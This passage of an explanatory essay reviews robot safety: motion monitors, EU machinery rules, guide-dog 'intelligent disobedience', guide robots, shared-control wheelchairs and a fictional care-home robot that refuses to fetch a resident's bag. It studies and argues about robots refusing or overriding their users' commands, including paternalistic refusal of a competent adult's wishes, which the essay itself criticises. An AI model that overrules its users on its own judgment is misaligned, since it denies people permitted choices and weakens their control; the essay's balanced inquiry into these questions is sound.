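|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 1.23 m/s | 0.58 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0.46 m/s | 0.13 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

A robot that relied on HD-Guard to avoid hitting people would have to move extremely slowly around them. It is therefore better to use a simple monitor to prevent collisions and an AI guard to judge what an action means. Choi and colleagues left collisions out of EMBGuard's training for this reason.

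*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a strict version of this design. AI models interpret the scene and propose a route, but only a separate gate can approve a command to move. The gate uses reachability analysis, which calculates where a robot could end up over a short period, to reject commands that might lead to a collision. The experiments took place in a supervised laboratory with speed limits and emergency stops, and the researchers warn that these precautions are not a safety certification.

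The guarantee holds only if the sensors locate the person and the brakes work as assumed. The monitor can interfere with the task. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that correcting a movement to avoid a collision adds delay. A correction may also leave the arm in a position the VLA never encountered in training. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) therefore aims for a high probability that the robot completes the task and stays within its safety limits throughout.

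Even a perfect monitor of this kind ignores the purpose of a movement.

| Limit | What the monitor can ensure | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The arm moves slowly near people | Slowly pouring hot tea into someone's lap |
| Force | The hand doesn't press too hard | Gently handing over a knife blade first |
| Distance | The arm stops before it touches anyone | Watering a plant above a power strip |

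*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI models that direct humanoids, has the same gap. Its five safety rules all use numerical thresholds, and the paper leaves rules such as not handing over a tool blade-first for future work.

The gap is most serious when standing still is also dangerous. Suppose a child is about to drink bleach from a bottle the robot has just put on the table. The robot is not moving or touching anyone, so it is within every limit. To help, it would have to recognise the bleach, predict that the child will drink it, and call an adult or take the bottle away. Choi and colleagues found that general AI models tend to detect visually obvious dangers such as fire and sharp objects, but more often miss contamination and toxic chemicals.

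A robot could combine the two methods by letting the AI guard add restrictions but never relax the monitor's limits. The bleach would still be dangerous whenever the guard failed to recognise it, so keeping it in a locked cupboard that the robot cannot open would be more reliable than either method.

### What European law will require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to involve an independent organisation, known as a notified body, in approving safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

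The Regulation also prohibits control systems that have self-evolving behaviour and can operate with some autonomy from making a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Safety software must allow data about its safety-related decisions to be recorded, and the data must remain available for a year so that authorities can check compliance. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

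These rules fit a robot that keeps learning in its owner's home. It is less clear whether they cover a model like HomeGuard, which stops learning after training. If they don't, a manufacturer might avoid the compulsory outside assessment even though the model's mistakes are just as hard to predict. The general duty to assess and reduce the machine's risks would still apply.

The rules also give manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions. A manufacturer could use a conventional monitor to check speed, force and distance, and present the AI guard as an extra feature. The monitor would be easier to approve, but the AI guard, which has to recognise hazards such as bleach, might then get less outside scrutiny.

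Some household robots may fall outside the Regulation because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU rules for low-voltage electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner fits that description easily, but a humanoid that cooks and lifts people is harder to classify.

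## Robots that overrule the person they serve

A household robot that moves a power strip before watering a plant is still doing what its owner asked. But when the command itself is dangerous, the robot has to refuse it or physically hold the person back. Guide dogs already do this, and most research on robots that refuse commands starts from their example.

### What a guide dog may refuse

Israel Guide Dog Center's *how does a dog know when to cross the street* explains that guide dogs cannot read traffic lights, so the blind person decides when to cross by listening to the traffic, then gives the command to go forward. The dog refuses if going forward is unsafe, which trainers call intelligent disobedience. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* gives the example of a dog refusing a command to step off a subway platform when there is no train.

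The handler makes nearly every other decision. According to The Seeing Eye's *Access & Advocacy*, the handler chooses the destination and the route. The dog can refuse to take the next step, but usually only until the car has passed. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* tells handlers whose dog hesitates to assess the traffic again before repeating the command, because electric cars are hard to hear.

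Handlers have to maintain this skill. Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023) describes an exercise in which the handler waits at a quiet side road until a car is about to pull in front, then says "Forward". The dog should disobey, and the handler praises it for doing so. If the dog becomes too wary and starts to "stick" at kerbs, the handler stops the exercise for a few days, much as an engineer would raise the threshold of an alarm that sounds too often. Handlers who rush can also undo the training, because a dog that they regularly push into the road learns that they want instant obedience. Even with good handling, Pilot Dogs warns, "a correct response can never be guaranteed", because dogs do not know how dangerous vehicles are.

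### Five steps from command to refusal

Only about 2% of blind people work with a guide dog, and breeding, training and placing one costs over $50,000. *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) proposes building a robot that could do a guide dog's job, and divides a justified refusal of a user's command into five steps.

In a hypothetical case, a woman reaches a kerb and says "forward" to her guide robot while an electric car that she can't hear is approaching. The robot stays where it is, so she says "hop up", the usual command for a guide dog that has stalled.

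1. **Standing goals.** The robot has permanent goals, above all to keep the handler safe.
2. **The user's present goal.** She wants to reach the pharmacy.
3. **The user's plan.** She intends to cross here, although there is another crossing nearby.
4. **Check for conflict.** Stepping out now would put her in front of the car, which conflicts with the goal of keeping her safe.
5. **Mediation.** The robot ignores "hop up". It can wait for the car to pass, or lead her to the other crossing if that route also reaches the pharmacy.

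The second and third steps make this more than collision avoidance. Mirsky and Stone do not count a wheelchair that refuses to hit a wall as intelligently disobedient, because it doesn't need to know where its user is going. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) adds the case of a turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't manage. A robot that predicts this can suggest another route early. But if it guesses the wrong destination, it may lead her somewhere she doesn't want to go, a risk that doesn't arise when a robot merely waits for a car to pass.

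Mediation is also a physical problem, because the robot must pull hard enough to hold the handler back but not so hard that she falls. It needs less force to correct a slow drift towards the edge of the pavement than to keep her away from a passing car. Mirsky and Stone want the robot to make the final decision in a few hazardous situations, whereas a smart cane can only advise. Their paper sets a challenge for other researchers and doesn't describe a working robot.

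### The Intelligent Disobedience Game

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a handler and a guide robot as players in a two-player game. The handler proposes an action, and the robot then either obeys, which carries out the action, or disobeys, which leaves everything as it was. The handler scores 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for being harmed, and either event ends the game.

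The handler can recognise a command that reaches the goal immediately, but cannot tell whether any other command is harmful or harmless. The robot can distinguish all three kinds. The table gives the robot's points in the version of the game meant for training software.

| Type of command | Robot obeys | Robot disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 0 | −1 |
| Harms the handler | −1 | +1 |
| Does neither | 0 | −1 |

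The robot therefore does best by refusing harmful commands and obeying all others. Hornig and Mirsky conclude that the handler can rely on the robot to prevent harm and will reach the goal if a safe route exists.

In one example, the handler stands at a corner two moves from a bakery. The left path leads to a second corner, where "forward" takes her to the bakery, and the right path ends in an open trench. She can't tell the paths apart, so she guesses. If the robot always obeys, she reaches the bakery half the time and falls into the trench half the time, for an average score of 0. If the robot refuses harmful commands, a wrong guess delays her only a little. She tries again and always reaches the bakery, for a score of 1.

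A third path could lead into a yard whose gate locks behind her and whose only other exit is across the trench. The robot would obey a command to enter, because entering harms nobody and refusing would lose it a point. Once inside, it would refuse every attempt to leave and gain a point each time. Hornig and Mirsky call such a place a safety trap. If she chooses among the three paths at random, she ends up in the yard half the time, safe but unable to leave.

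Hornig and Mirsky argue that the handler avoids traps by choosing commands that eventually lead to the goal, but in this example she cannot identify those commands. The game therefore gives a stronger guarantee of safety than of reaching the goal. They see it as an advantage that the robot needs no reward for reaching the goal, since this makes it simpler to design, but in the yard it also means the robot has no incentive to help her get there.

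The game also assumes that the environment never changes. At a real kerb, "forward" is dangerous now and safe ten seconds later. Refusing can also cause harm, because a handler who stops halfway across a road may be in the path of the next car. Finally, the handler at the street crossing wrongly believes that "forward" is the way to her goal, a mistake the handler in the game never makes.

The robot in the game makes no errors. If it missed 5% of harmful commands at random, a handler who tried to cross the trench 14 times would more likely than not fall in. Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge that traps are especially dangerous with a faulty robot.

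### Guide robots that block unsafe moves

Existing guide robots use a simpler process than the five steps. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-legged robot with a rigid harness and a filter that blocks unsafe moves. Before each move, the filter calculates the area that the robot and handler would pass through, and blocks the move if a laser scanner detects an obstacle there. Including the handler matters because a gap wide enough for the robot may be too narrow for both. To predict where the handler would be, the researchers recorded three visually impaired people and six sighted people in eye masks as they walked with the robot.

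In simulation, the robot without the filter had 8.2 collisions per run with ideal sensors and 4.0 with noisy ones. Adding the filter to the same software cut these figures to 1.4 and 3.2. The best versions, which also used a weaker filter during training, had 0.04 and 1.5. Noisy sensors remove much of the filter's benefit, and sensor readings on a real street are noisier than in most simulations. The real robot also guided people over routes of more than 100 metres.

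A robot can tolerate a badly timed command without refusing it outright. The one in *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) scores 40 possible paths, and a command to turn only makes the robot favor some of them, so the handler can say "left" a little early without being led into a wall.

Users want this kind of help but dislike surprises. In *BUDD-e* (2025), visually impaired volunteers at a Milan hospital praised a guide robot for not making unexpected decisions, which they said guide dogs sometimes do. Participants in *Understanding Expectations for a Robotic Guide Dog for Visually Impaired People* (2025) wanted comprehensive control over the robot, and explanations significantly improved their experience. Someone who dislikes surprises on a hospital visit might still welcome an unexpected intervention at a kerb, especially if the robot explained it.

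### Wheelchairs that share the steering

Some wheelchairs resist unsafe commands, and researchers have tested them with the people most likely to need them. The chair that How, Wang and Mihailidis built for *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (2013) blocks the joystick only in the direction of an obstacle. If the chair stands still for about two seconds, a voice suggests turning left or right. In the researchers' own tests, the chair stopped for all 100 obstacles, but it was travelling at only 0.16 metres per second.

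Five care-home residents enrolled in the trial and two finished it. Both had fewer collisions with the system than without it, and one went from completing 10% of right turns without a collision to completing all of them. But some collisions still happened, even in front of the chair, and neither resident became clearly faster. One resident followed 76.5% of the spoken suggestions and the other followed 56.4%. Results from two participants only suggest that the idea can work.

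A wheelchair that blocks the joystick leaves the user to find another way around the obstacle. *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) compared this approach with stronger assistance. Ten care-home residents aged 62 to 98 tried a chair that stopped before obstacles, one that steered away from them, and one that drove itself. A researcher simulated the software using a second joystick.

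Each resident ranked the three modes after each of five driving tasks, which gave 50 comparisons for each pair of modes. Residents preferred steering away to stopping 28 times and the reverse nine times. They preferred steering away to automatic driving 26 times and the reverse 17 times. They had no preference in the rest of these comparisons. Real software might be less popular because it would make more mistakes than the researcher did.

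The averages hide strong disagreement. One resident wanted automatic driving all day, and another always wanted to drive herself. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted automatic driving only when his symptoms left him no choice. One woman wanted the chair to go where she chose "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it did not hurt anyone. In an earlier trial summarised by How and colleagues, sharing control helped most users, but those with high cognitive ability may have fought the assistance.

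The user's corrections can also protect against the machine's errors. In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 adults without disabilities drive a wheelchair through a corridor of obstacles, twice in each of three modes. In the shared mode, the wheelchair drove itself, but the user could adjust its course with a joystick.

| Mode | Collisions in 42 runs | Average time | Share of time using the joystick |
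|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27 | 92 s | 61% |
| Automatic | 158 | 73 s | None |
| Shared | 18 | 73 s | 14% |

Shared control had far fewer collisions than automatic driving, but the difference from manual driving was not statistically significant. All participants drove manually first and used shared control last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The clearest finding is that this chair needed someone who could overrule it. Participants rated the automatic mode's obstacle avoidance a median of 1 out of 5.

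### The resident who wants his bag

At a kerb, the robot and its handler have the same goal, but only the robot has detected the car. If it told her about the car, she would withdraw her command. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) applies the five steps to a case where the robot and the person may not share a goal.

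Mohammed, a fictional care-home resident with respiratory problems and depression, misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag from another room. The robot offers him chewing gum from the room he is in. When he insists on the bag, the robot infers that he wants a cigarette, refuses to fetch it, and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse.

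Paster and colleagues criticise their own solution for assuming that Mohammed wants to protect his health, when he may prefer to smoke given the choice. The bag might also contain a phone that he wants for entertainment. Stopping him from getting the phone would be an ordinary false alarm, which better information could fix. The smoking problem would remain even if the robot could see the cigarettes, because Mohammed already knows that smoking is bad for his lungs. The robot would be overruling his values rather than just correcting a mistake, as it did at the kerb.

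Under the threshold formula, if one cigarette does Mohammed 5 units of harm and withholding his bag does 10, the robot should refuse only if it is at least 10 / 15, or 67%, sure that he wants to smoke. If he intends to smoke beside a neighbour's oxygen supply, and the possible fire counts as 1,000 units of harm, the threshold drops to about 1%. But if Mohammed thinks the pleasure of smoking is worth the damage to his lungs, refusing prevents no net harm by his own values, so no level of certainty would justify refusing for his sake.

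When the robot refuses to fetch the bag, he is free to get it himself only if he can walk to the other room. For someone who depends on the robot to move things, the refusal has the same effect as a ban.

### Protection and the right to take risks

Protection is easiest to justify when the harm is severe and permanent, and the person is likely to regret the choice. Addiction makes regret more likely, since Mohammed may want a cigarette now and regret it tomorrow. The care home is also responsible for his health. Accepting some protection can increase a person's freedom. Five of the ten residents in the study by Viswanathan and colleagues had already failed to get permission to use a powered wheelchair, so a chair that sometimes overruled them would let them go places they could not otherwise reach alone.

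A competent adult usually knows better than a robot whether a risk is worth taking. Being overruled is also harmful in itself, particularly for someone who has already lost control over his mealtimes and front door. A nurse might ignore an occasional cigarette in the garden, but a robot could enforce a smoking ban every day. Too much help may also weaken a person's skills. One wheelchair user worried that she would forget how to drive her chair if it always drove itself.

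The second argument seems stronger when a competent adult's choice endangers only himself. The robot can warn him, offer an alternative and then do as he asks. Nagging him would also be overreach.

Impaired capacity can justify overruling a person, but only on decisions they cannot understand. The woman who wanted to go the wrong way was often confused and admitted that her judgement wasn't always good, but she could still express a clear wish and set a sensible limit on it. A wheelchair could respect both by letting her take the wrong corridor but stopping at the top of the stairs. Mohammed's depression doesn't by itself show that he can't decide whether to smoke.

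A robot is poorly placed to judge on the spot whether a resident has the capacity to make a particular decision. Cars designed not to start for drunk drivers have difficulty distinguishing drunkenness from tiredness, and capacity is harder to observe than either. It would be better for people who know the resident to agree with him in advance, where possible, on what the robot may refuse, and to review the list as his condition changes.

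Danger to others matters more than capacity, because people can accept a risk for themselves but not for their neighbours. A fire in a care home threatens residents who cannot get out of bed. The robot can therefore refuse to bring Mohammed a lighter indoors without judging whether smoking is good for him. If he wants to smoke alone in the garden, that reason mostly no longer applies.

### Reasons and the last word

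*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should refuse an order only if it can justify the refusal, and that people should be able to override it for some reasons but not others. To override a refusal, the user must have the authority to give the order and must accept liability for the result.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
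|---|---|
| The machine cannot do the task | No |
| The task endangers the user | Yes |
| The task endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| The task would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The machine has a more efficient use for its time | In an emergency |

The second and third rows fit the argument above. The fifth is harder to defend, because one of the paper's examples of an unethical task is sending phishing emails, which harm other people. The paper is also inconsistent about guide robots. The table lets users override a refusal that protects them, but the text says a blind person should not be able to override the robot when a driver is running a red light.

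Requiring the robot to give reasons would help Mohammed. If it says that it won't bring the bag because it expects him to smoke, he can reply that he wants his phone. But the right to override the robot depends on which reason it gives. A manufacturer worried about lawsuits could claim that nearly every refusal prevents danger to others, so somebody outside the company has to be able to check the reasons. Accepting liability is also a poor test for a resident with dementia, who may agree without understanding what it means.

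### Permission to touch

A robot can usually refuse a command by doing nothing, but grabbing somebody's arm is a new action that the person may never have agreed to. Even a movement gentle enough to stay within every force limit can be unwelcome. *Initiation Safety* (Meng and Cruz, 2026) proposes a separate check before a robot's first social action that is hard to undo, such as a greeting, an uninvited grasp or a step into someone's personal space.

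The researchers have built the check only for speech. Their humanoid first turns its head towards a person who makes brief eye contact, then turns its body if the person keeps paying attention. The robot may speak only once these signals and a separate score for the person's engagement are strong enough. In a replay of one recorded encounter, the check delayed the first word from about 3 seconds to about 10. The researchers propose a user study to find out whether people prefer this, and leave reaching and approaching for later work.

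### When there is no time to ask

A seven-second delay does little harm before a greeting, but a person who loses their balance can hit the floor in about one second. The check also relies on eye contact, which a blind person may not make and an unconscious person cannot. The robot therefore has to get permission for emergency touch in advance. When it arrives, a resident could tell it whether it may try to steady her if she stumbles, and she could change her mind at any time. A guide robot's user gives similar permission by holding the harness.

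A robot can act first and give its reasons afterward. Saying "Stop, there's a car coming from your left" takes about two seconds, and a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in that time. The robot should hold its position immediately and explain as soon as it can.

An override also helps little in those two seconds and could be dangerous, as it was when fighter pilots briefly interfered with an automatic recovery. Once the car has passed, the handler doesn't need one. This suggests a way to resolve the inconsistency in the proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues: the robot may refuse for a few seconds because of a danger the handler hasn't noticed, but the longer it refuses, the stronger her claim to make the final decision. If the robot still won't move when the road is quiet, its sensor may be faulty, and she needs a way to make it go or to let go of it safely.

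Emergencies are hardest when the robot has no advance permission and doing nothing is also dangerous. Suppose Mohammed is smoking in the garden, as he is entitled to, and drops his cigarette on the blanket over his knees. He did not agree to be burned when he chose to smoke, so this is an accident like the one at the kerb. If he can brush the cigarette off, the robot only needs to shout. If he can't and the blanket is starting to burn, the robot should pull it away without waiting for an answer, provided it can do so without injuring him. It can explain and apologise afterwards, but the emergency does not entitle it to take away his remaining cigarettes.
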